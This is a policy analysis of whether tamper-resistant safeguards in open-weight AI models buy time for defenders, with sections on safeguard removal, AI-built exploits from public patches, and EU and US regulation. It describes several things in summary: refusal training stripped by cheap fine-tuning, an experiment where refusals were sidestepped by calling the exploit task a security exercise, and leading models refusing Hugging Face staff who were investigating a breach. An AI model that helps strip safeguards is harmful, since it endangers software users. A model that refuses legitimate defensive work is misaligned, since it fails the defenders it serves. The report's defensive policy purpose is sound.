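The table compares misuse that begins in month 5 with misuse that a safeguard delays until month 7. The last row covers defenders who do nothing until the attacks begin, so the formula doesn't apply to it.

| Repairs | Damage if misuse starts in month 5 | Damage if it starts in month 7 | Saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start at once, take 12 months | $204 million | $104 million | $100 million |
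| Start at once, take 10 months | $125 million | $45 million | $80 million |
| Start when misuse starts, take 12 months | $600 million | $600 million | Nothing |

A two-month delay halves the damage in the first row, even though the safeguard fails completely afterwards. In the last row, the delay postpones the damage by two months without reducing it. Faster repairs make the delay somewhat less valuable, but damage is lowest when the delay and faster repairs are combined.

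For some kinds of misuse, defenders can fix little during a delay. If a new image model lets people make sexual images of anyone, delaying that misuse by two months spares the people they would have targeted in those months but does almost nothing for later victims.

### The gap between closed and open models

Defenders who got access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing in April 2026 found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. About five months after Anthropic announced that model, the public had the weights of GLM-5.3, which was nearly as good at building exploits.

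That interval is fairly typical. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), puts open models four to seven months behind closed ones. AISI matched each leading open model with closed models that performed about as well and counted the months between their releases. On 70 short security tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got about as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI gives this second result less weight because it has fewer such networks than short tasks.

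For most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months. Other estimates fall within the newer range. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released four months earlier, and that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the best American models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the gap at six to seven months on an index compiled by Epoch AI.

Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview accounts for only part of the five months. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was widely available and that AISI had found it might be even better than Mythos Preview at security tasks. It also described how Niels Provos, a former Google engineer, built software that used older models, some of them open, to look for flaws unknown to a program's makers. So some attackers could probably get similar help well before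 GLM-5.3 came out. But someone using GPT-5.5 had to go through OpenAI, which could monitor the account and close it.

The restriction also kept the model from most defenders. Fortune (2026) reported that some security experts and open-source developers would have preferred a general release, so that everyone could look for flaws and fix them. A delay is less useful when only a company's chosen partners can take advantage of it, although a general release would have given attackers the model on the same day as defenders.

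### Attackers read the fixes too

A vulnerability is still dangerous after a defender has found it, and even after a programmer has written the fix. While users wait to receive the fix, attackers can study it to work out what was wrong. Security researchers call this period the patch gap. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested whether GLM-5.3 could take advantage of it.

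A team at Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet sent to users. The model had up to 48 hours to build a web page that would steal a file from anyone who visited it. It succeeded against all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. For the most recent versions, GLM-5.3 also had to use a flaw that nobody had disclosed, which the team reported and Mozilla then repaired.

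The team spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including experiments and a realistic test environment. A hacker starting from nothing would have to do some of the same work, but could then share the set-up with others. Similar attacks on Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing, but the team doesn't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe from better prompts or better models.

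Every flaw that defenders fix through projects like Glasswing therefore gives attackers another fix to read. Ament and colleagues want developers to keep security fixes private until they can distribute them and to shorten the wait after that. Firefox and Chrome already update weekly, which is too slow against an attack that takes two days to prepare. A longer adaptation buffer solves this problem only if defenders use it to speed up their updates.

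Refusal training did not affect the result. The team described the task as a security exercise, and neither Z.ai nor any other provider of the model blocked it.

### After GLM-5.3

Nathan Lambert, who wrote *Open Language Models*, argued in early October that the feared wave of attacks hadn't come. GLM-5.3's weights had been public for over a month, and there was little public sign that much had changed. Lambert also wrote that if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". There would have been more security incidents, he thought, and the danger would have grown faster, but it wouldn't have jumped to a new level. People who warned of catastrophe had in effect made a testable prediction, and Lambert thought they were likely to be proved wrong.

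On 21 and 22 October, software projects and companies disclosed so many serious flaws and break-ins that people began to speak of "Black October". The most alarming were two flaws in PHP, a programming language that nearly 70% of websites use. *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (Sabin, 2026) reports that these flaws let an attacker take over a web server without a password. Some sites, including parts of Wikipedia, went offline until staff could install the fix.

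On 30 October, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that he largely stood by the earlier claim but was "nervous about it". He now doubted that "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry works with software, and he gave more credit to people in AI safety who had predicted a period of instability. He thought little separated technology companies having to work extra hard from public infrastructure failing. So far, he wrote, the chaos had been confined to those who run large digital products, but that could change.

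Lambert backed away from his earlier view of how disruptive AI hacking will be, but that doesn't establish that open models caused the October wave, and most of the evidence points to other causes. Silcock (2026), in *Is this the new cyber normal?*, reports that two security teams found the PHP flaws and built working attacks with closed models from OpenAI and Google. A 2024 audit had found one of the flaws, but PHP's developers set it aside because nobody could see how to exploit it. According to Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, OpenAI says that AI found the flaws before attackers did.

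Many of the other disclosures concerned old discoveries. Le Fil IA's *Octobre noir* (2026), an automated French summary of a newsletter, cites a count by Joshua Achiam in which only four of about 16 major incidents took place that week. The same summary puts newly recorded vulnerabilities at about 15,000 a month, up from 4,000 in April. That rise began before GLM-5.3 existed, so the model can't explain its start. Just Security notes that attackers have historically exploited only 5% to 6% of discovered vulnerabilities, though models that build exploits by themselves could raise that share.

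Silcock reports that attackers were exploiting the PHP flaws before the official fix came out, after one security firm leaked a video of the exploit and another published its own fixes six hours early. Observers cited by Le Fil IA saw no evidence that this happened on a large scale. Le Fil IA also reports that a group aligned with China used ARTEX, an openly available program for running AI agents that break into networks, to attack the Microsoft accounts of more than 2,250 organisations. An open program like this can run on a closed model, so the case doesn't show that an open-weight model was involved.

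No attacks were traced to GLM-5.3 in its first month, but this is only weak evidence that it did no harm. A hacker who runs the model privately leaves no account for a company to investigate, and victims rarely learn which model an attacker used. The Firefox experiment shows what an attacker could have done with GLM-5.3 during those weeks, but nobody knows how many tried.

### Has a safeguard in the weights ever bought this kind of time?

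The known cases are discouraging. People posted altered versions of GLM-5.3 within days of its release, and one engineer partly undid the exclusion of viruses from Evo 2 in a weekend. Stability AI's filtered image generator couldn't delay misusers who still had the unfiltered one. Successes are harder to notice, though, and some safeguards may have delayed misuse without any record of it, because nobody documents the altered copies that hobbyists try and fail to make.

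A safeguard can delay misuse by months only if it takes months to remove, and an attacker can shorten that time by renting more chips. Anthropic's work on GLM-5.3 took 2,200 chip-hours, which would be 22 hours on 100 chips if the work divided evenly. To hold off an attacker with 100 chips for three months, a safeguard would have to take 216,000 chip-hours to remove, about 100 times as many. At Anthropic's rate of $2 per chip-hour, that would cost $432,000, far more than anyone has needed to spend on removing a safeguard so far. An attacker with 1,000 chips would still finish in nine days.

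Chips don't speed up some parts of the work, such as collecting the hazardous documents needed to restore filtered-out knowledge. Data filtering is therefore the most likely of today's methods to delay misuse in biology by weeks or months, at least until somebody shares a good collection of those documents.

The release of the next open model also limits how long a safeguard can delay misuse. Moonshot promised to release the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro by 4 November, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings*, Lambert's (2026) podcast with Florian Brand. Ament and colleagues thought early results suggested that this model might be stronger than GLM-5.3 at this kind of hacking. So even a perfect safeguard on GLM-5.3 would have delayed misuse by only about two months, unless Moonshot had built one too. Two months is worth having if defenders are making repairs in that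 time. In practice, GLM-5.3's refusal training delayed skilled attackers by very little, and the five-month delay before its release came from open models lagging behind closed ones.

### What safeguards cost defenders

When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's staff wanted AI help investigating. The leading American models refused, so the staff used GLM-5.2 instead, Axios reports. Investigators have to handle the attacker's code and methods, and their requests about these look much like an attacker's.

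Those refusals came from models that companies host, so the case doesn't directly count against safeguards in open weights. But if GLM-5.2 had come with refusals that nobody could remove and that covered this work, the investigators would have had to look elsewhere again. Defenders can avoid this problem today because they can remove weak safeguards as easily as attackers can. Every improvement in tamper resistance makes removal harder for defenders too.

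People disagree about how much open models help defenders overall. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, says that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes a critic, Papadatos, who considers this overstated. The July case shows that an open model can be useful in an emergency, which is less than Delangue claims.

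A company that hosts its model can make exceptions to its safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting flaws, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Open weights are the same for everyone who downloads them. A developer could publish a guarded version and host an unguarded one for vetted defenders, but those defenders would lose the privacy and independence that make open models attractive.

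Safeguards can also make a model less useful to ordinary users. TAR lowers a model's general knowledge enough to deter most people from using it. Filtering the training data does much less damage, though a biologist might notice the loss of the harmless documents that the cruder filter in *Deep Ignorance* discarded. These losses last as long as people use the model, even if misusers get around the safeguard after a month.

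False confidence could be the most harmful of these drawbacks. If a developer had released a dangerous model because of the first claims for TAR, which its creators later scaled down, the developer could not have withdrawn it. Defenders can make a similar mistake. In the invented example, if they hear that a safeguard will hold for two months and wait that long to start their repairs, the damage returns to $204 million, the same as with no safeguard.

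### Other ways to spend the effort

Tom Uren thinks almost all effort should go into defence. He calls the attempt to keep dangerous models from bad actors unwinnable and wants governments to prepare for a world in which everyone has a model as capable as Mythos on their desk. That means tightening security across government and business, which he expects to be difficult.

The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that focusing on keeping models from bad actors may divert money and attention from improving infrastructure. Safeguards built into a model's weights compete less directly with that work, because the machine-learning researchers who build them mostly wouldn't otherwise be updating a hospital's servers. The competition is more direct for a developer like Z.ai, whose own models can look for flaws in other people's software.

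Better patching has a large advantage over any safeguard because a repaired browser is protected from that flaw whether the attacker uses GLM-5.3, a closed model or no AI at all. Screening DNA orders has the same advantage. Companies that make DNA for laboratories can refuse orders for dangerous sequences, whichever model the customer consulted. Toner names such screening among the measures to expand during a buffer. Screening can't stop someone who obtains the material elsewhere, so it adds an obstacle at one stage of a long project.

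Hosting sites can slow the spread of altered models by deleting them. When anyone can strip a model's safeguards for a small sum, sites have to keep deleting new copies. Tamper resistance would leave them fewer copies to find if it meant that only a few people could remove the safeguards. Sites can also start deleting altered copies after a release, when the developer can no longer change the released model.

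Developers can also delay the release itself. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, during which it gave selected security partners access to the model. It also offered to scan open-source projects, and claims that its models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai added protections including refusal training and software to screen requests and monitor the model's work. Of these, only the refusal training is in the weights.

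In the invented example, two weeks would save about $28 million if defenders used them. Two weeks is long enough for two Firefox updates but far too short for something like the PHP repair, which took about two months from discovery to release. A hold is certain to delay tampering, though, because nobody can strip safeguards from weights they don't have, or fine-tune them. It may also suit developers commercially. Moonshot kept the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro to itself for about two weeks, which Brand describes as a period of exclusive access.

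Supporters of safeguards reply to Uren that society can use both safeguards and adaptation. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) accept that limiting the spread of AI gets harder as more developers appear and also obstructs good uses. They propose adaptation as a complement to such limits. AISI likewise expects the available measures to reduce risk most when combined. The invented example partly supports them, since delay is worth little unless someone is making repairs. It is uncertain whether anyone will. Semafor doubted that Mythos would finally prompt people to fix security, partly because governments exploit the same flaws for spying.

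Uren himself defends temporary measures elsewhere in the same newsletter. He compares shutting down criminal services that keep returning to mowing a lawn, which is worth doing even though the grass grows back. By that reasoning, a safeguard can be worth having even if it will eventually fail. But police can shut a service down again, whereas a developer can't change weights it has already released. The case for building in good safeguards before release is strongest in biology, where vaccines and stockpiles take years to prepare and filtering has little effect on most users. In computer security, where attackers and defenders use the same skills and a fix can reach users within days, extra money is probably better spent on faster updates.

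## Should developers or governments require durable safeguards?

Governments can't sensibly require open models to have safeguards that survive all tampering, because nobody knows how to build them. They can require developers to find out, before release, what a model will do once its safeguards are removed. European rules already partly require this, and a failed California bill would have gone further. In both cases, lawmakers also had to decide when an altered model stops being the original developer's responsibility.

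### When an altered copy counts as a new model

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. The bill, preserved in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Before releasing such a model, a developer would have had to take reasonable care to prevent it and its derivatives from causing or materially enabling a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The developer would also have had to explain how its tests accounted for later modifications, including the removal of safeguards.

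Under SB 1047, someone who fine-tuned a covered model would have become the developer of a new one only if they used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. Otherwise, the original developer's duty of care would still have applied. Developers would have needed to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled, so this requirement didn't rule out open release. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, written by supporters of the bill, also says that open release would have been allowed, though developers would have had to run safety tests first.

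The threshold changed while the bill was going through the legislature. Mowshowitz's *SB 1047 Is Weakened* describes a draft that set it at a quarter of the computing used to train the original model, and required developers to disclose enough information for others to calculate it. A later version, summarised by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, used the fixed number of operations but did not yet include the $10 million condition.

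In the bill's final wording, the clause on fine-tuned derivatives covered only copies whose fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, a copy fine-tuned for $1,200 to remove its refusals was neither a derivative nor a new model. This was probably a drafting mistake, since the bill elsewhere required developers to plan for that kind of change.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), someone who modifies a model becomes its provider, with a provider's legal duties, if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Systemic risk is the EU AI Act's term for large-scale dangers specific to the most advanced models. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. The guidelines aren't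 binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

| | Original models covered | An altered model counts as new | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | More than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | At least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and more than $10 million | 30% for the smallest covered model, 3% for one trained with ten times the computing |
| EU guidelines | Presumed to pose systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations | More than a third of the original's training computing | 33% at any size |

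Each threshold is a judgement about how much retraining counts as making a new model. The Commission reasons that the first developer can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. It chose a fraction of the original training computation instead of a fixed amount because the same modification takes more computation on a larger model. But developers usually train larger models on more data, so a modification that uses a fixed amount of data becomes a smaller fraction of the original training as models grow.

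Removing safeguards takes far less computing than either threshold. Anthropic's work on GLM-5.3 took about 2,200 chip-hours, or around 4 × 10²¹ operations if its chips did as much work per hour as those that trained the *Deep Ignorance* models. SB 1047's threshold is nearly 7,000 times higher. For any model above the EU's systemic-risk threshold, a third of the original computing is at least 750 times higher.

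The European computing test would almost never cover someone who strips a model's refusals, even though doing so could significantly change the model's systemic risk, which is the Commission's stated reason for treating someone as a provider. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently use a third of the original model's training compute. Hobbyists may fall outside the rules anyway, because the Act applies to models that people supply in the course of a commercial activity.

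A threshold for assigning responsibility would also make a poor standard for durability. To withstand any modification smaller than a third of the original training, the *Deep Ignorance* models would have to resist fine-tuning on up to 183 billion tokens, whereas the longest attack in that study used about 305 million.

### What European law asks of open models

The EU's AI Act exempts many open models from its documentation rules, but not those with systemic risk. Developers of those models must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft or intrusion. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. The code calls for safety measures robust enough to withstand adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaks, and lets developers take account of how they plan to release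 the model.

That is the closest current law comes to requiring durable safeguards. It doesn't specify how many training steps a safeguard must withstand or how much removing it must cost, so a developer could argue that a weak safeguard is enough for a model that wouldn't be very dangerous without it. This would be much harder to argue for a dangerous model. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) add in *Beyond the Binary* that the code emphasises safeguards, documentation and warnings before release because open models are difficult to monitor afterwards.

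Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office can also order providers to withdraw a model (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Withdrawing an open model would stop new downloads from official sources but would not affect existing copies. The Commission's power to examine a model is therefore most useful before release.

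It may not have the staff to use that power often. The evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

### The United States and China

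The US government considered restricting open weights in 2024 and decided against it. In a report that July, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, found too little evidence to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It advised the government to collect and evaluate evidence and be ready to act if the risks grew. The report came out two years before GLM-5.3, so it is of little help in judging whether the evidence would justify restrictions now.

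In early December 2026, Congress had three major frontier AI proposals before it. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. For open weights, the main difference is when the government could step in. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release, while a refusal can still keep the weights private. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for harm their models do to third parties through unintended actions. It isn't obvious that developers would also be liable when a criminal strips out the safeguards and deliberately uses the model to do harm. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards,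 so any pressure for durable safeguards would have to come from its evaluations and the threat of a block.

China's binding rules on generative AI, in force since 2023, apply to open and closed models alike. Özcan and colleagues say the rules focus mainly on controlling content and protecting intellectual property and users' rights, and less on the dangers of advanced models. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, has also issued guidance on open models. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, the committee wants developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, tell users about risks and their own responsibilities, and specify prohibited uses. Those measures may help honest users but wouldn't hinder someone who had already decided to break the rules.

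### What developers promise and what they publish

Where no law sets a standard, developers' own policies decide how strong a safeguard has to be, and some policies let that depend on what competitors do. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company may relax its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also commits to keeping its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

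The clause follows the logic of marginal risk, but its weakness is that each developer can cite the others as justification. Its conditions help, especially the public announcement, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met most of them. The European code similarly exempts developers from its measures against theft of the weights if a model is less capable than one anyone can already download. That is sensible for a single model, since a thief would gain little, but it also means that one developer's open release can lower the legal expectations for all developers of less capable models.

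Outsiders can rarely check how durable a safeguard is. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten of the open language model families released in 2025 that were most downloaded as of that October. They also read the reports for several image and video generators that people often use for deepfakes. Six of the ten language-model reports mentioned choosing training data for safety, some in only a sentence or two. None of the reports, whether for language, image or video models, mentioned tamper-resistant training or a staged release. Only OpenAI reported testing its model, gpt-oss, by fine-tuning it for harmful uses.

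A developer may have done such work without publishing it, as Casper and colleagues point out. The survey also came too early to include the models of 2026. But the most detailed public account of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards came from a competitor, about a month after the weights were released. Casper and colleagues also report that several major developers don't consistently protect good-faith researchers from legal action, and that some make outside testing harder by putting up legal or technical obstacles.

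Voluntary commitments are becoming more common. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025 and note that a few jurisdictions have begun to make some of these practices legal requirements.

### Two proposals for deciding what to release

*Beyond the Binary* proposes to make a model's openness depend on how safe its developer can show it to be. Most models could still be open to everyone. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, researchers would have to apply and be vetted before downloading the weights, much as they do for medical data from UK Biobank. Others could experiment with the model in a controlled environment without seeing the weights. Government AI safety institutes would lead the work on thresholds and tests, with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons.

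Özcan and colleagues also want developers and research funders to fund safeguards in the weights. They name TAR, unlearning and a form of encryption that would let only people with a key modify a model. They admit that all three methods are at an early stage, and the record of the first two is a reason not to let any release depend on them yet. They think a developer that can't release a model safely shouldn't release it at all, and they accept that some models may never qualify for any open tier.

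Under vetted access, one dishonest or careless researcher could make the weights public, since they are easy to copy. The comparison with medical data partly obscures this risk. The risk grows with the number of people who have the weights, so the scheme works best for a small group.

The framework by Concordia AI and GLM-5.3's developer, Z.AI, sorts models into three zones. Developers may release green models openly. They must protect yellow models further, such as by staging the release or limiting access to approved users, and must hold back red models. To count as green, a model must pose an acceptable risk even after someone has removed its safeguards or fine-tuned it for harm. The framework therefore treats tests with hostile fine-tuning as necessary before release. It also recommends setting the threshold for dangerous abilities lower for open models than for closed ones, because more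 people can misuse an open model and nobody can monitor its use.

This test lets developers choose their safeguards. A developer could pass by showing either that the model is harmless with its safeguards removed or that removing them is so difficult that the remaining risk is acceptable. A durable safeguard would then let a company release a model it would otherwise have to restrict, which would give companies a much stronger commercial reason to build durable safeguards than they have today.

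The framework is voluntary, and it presents GLM-5.3 as a good example of staged release. But copies with the safeguards removed appeared quickly, and the model was good at hacking. It is hard to see how GLM-5.3 could have counted as green under the framework's own test, unless Z.ai judged that society's defences were good enough to handle the risk.

### The case for a mandate

Developers have little reason to pay for durable safeguards voluntarily. Casper and colleagues call research on them a risky investment with limited rewards for private companies. The benefits go mostly to people who never use the model, while its users notice only the drawbacks, as Stability AI found with its filtered image generator. A legal requirement would keep the developers it covered from losing customers to less careful rivals within that group. It would also create demand for methods that currently have almost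 no buyers.

The same reasoning applies when users can switch to another model. In the earlier example with three equally capable open models, the safeguard worked only if all three developers added it. A mandate could get them all to add it, but voluntary action is unlikely to, because each developer gains by being the only one to leave it out.

### The case against one

The first difficulty is that developers can't meet a demanding standard, especially for hacking, where data filtering is least likely to help. If a law required the developer of a model like GLM-5.3 to prevent anyone with $100,000 to spend from accessing its hacking abilities, the developer could comply only by keeping the weights private. Such a law would in effect ban the open release of capable models. A ban may be the right policy for some models, but legislators should then argue for it openly and weigh what researchers,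 small companies and defenders would lose.

A weaker standard would be easier to meet but also easier to game. If the law required a safeguard to survive 1,000 steps of fine-tuning, a developer could choose favourable settings or train the model to resist the official test. TAR's first results showed that such a test can mislead even when nobody is trying to cheat. Casper and colleagues warn that without common tests, developers have an incentive to build superficial safeguards that do well in evaluations. A legal penalty for failing would strengthen that incentive.

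Foreign developers are the other main difficulty. Many of the most capable open models are Chinese. If American or European law applied only to domestic developers, misusers could switch to a foreign model, and honest customers might too. The EU's rules do cover foreign companies that put a model on the European market. But under the Commission's guidelines, a foreign developer can avoid a provider's duties by clearly excluding its model from that market. Those duties then fall on any company that builds the model into a product for Europe. Criminals can still download the model, and its licence terms are unlikely to stop them. Özcan and colleagues cite reports that Chinese researchers used Meta's Llama for military work although the licence forbade it.

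This weakens the case for a national mandate more than the case for an international one. Z.ai helped write a framework that calls for testing models against hostile fine-tuning, so not all Chinese developers reject the idea. A national rule could also have some effect if a country's own developers were the first to release a model with a dangerous ability, but only until a foreign substitute appeared.

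### Requiring tests instead of results

Requiring developers to test their models by tampering with them would avoid some of these problems, because developers can already do it. OpenAI did so for gpt-oss, and Anthropic spent about $4,400 on computing to remove GLM-5.3's refusals. A thorough test would cost far more, since it should also try to teach the model new harmful skills, but the expense would still be modest for a company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars developing a model. Small developers could be spared most of this cost. The framework by Concordia AI and Z.AI recommends simpler evaluations for models well below the frontier.

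The law would have to make developers publish their methods and results, with dangerous details removed, and let outsiders repeat the tests. It would also have to specify what happens when a model does badly. Without clear criteria, which METR found missing from OpenAI's evaluation of gpt-oss, the developer would still make the decision. SB 1047 would have forbidden release if there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm. An early version explicitly counted abilities that would appear only after fine-tuning, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. Courts would have had to define "unreasonable", which is a burden on developers, but the standard could have become stricter as safeguards improved.

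In biology, governments could go one step further and require developers of the most capable models to filter their training data. Filtering took little computing and did little damage to the models in *Deep Ignorance*, but those models were small, so a detailed rule would be premature. Regulators would also struggle to check compliance. Casper and colleagues discuss cryptographic methods that could let a developer prove it had left out certain data without revealing the rest, but these need far too much computing for a large model. For now, inspectors would have to examine the training data or the company's records, and test the model on the excluded material.

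Testing the original model can't settle who should be responsible for an altered copy, and Concordia AI and Z.AI treat that question as open. The person who removes a model's safeguards may be anonymous, and the original developer can't supervise them. Hosting sites are easier to regulate because they can see and remove what people upload, although the framework notes that restrictions on an original model often disappear when somebody uploads a modified version. A rule requiring large sites to check for copies of the most dangerous models with their safeguards removed would also cover foreign models, as long as people downloaded them from sites subject to the law.
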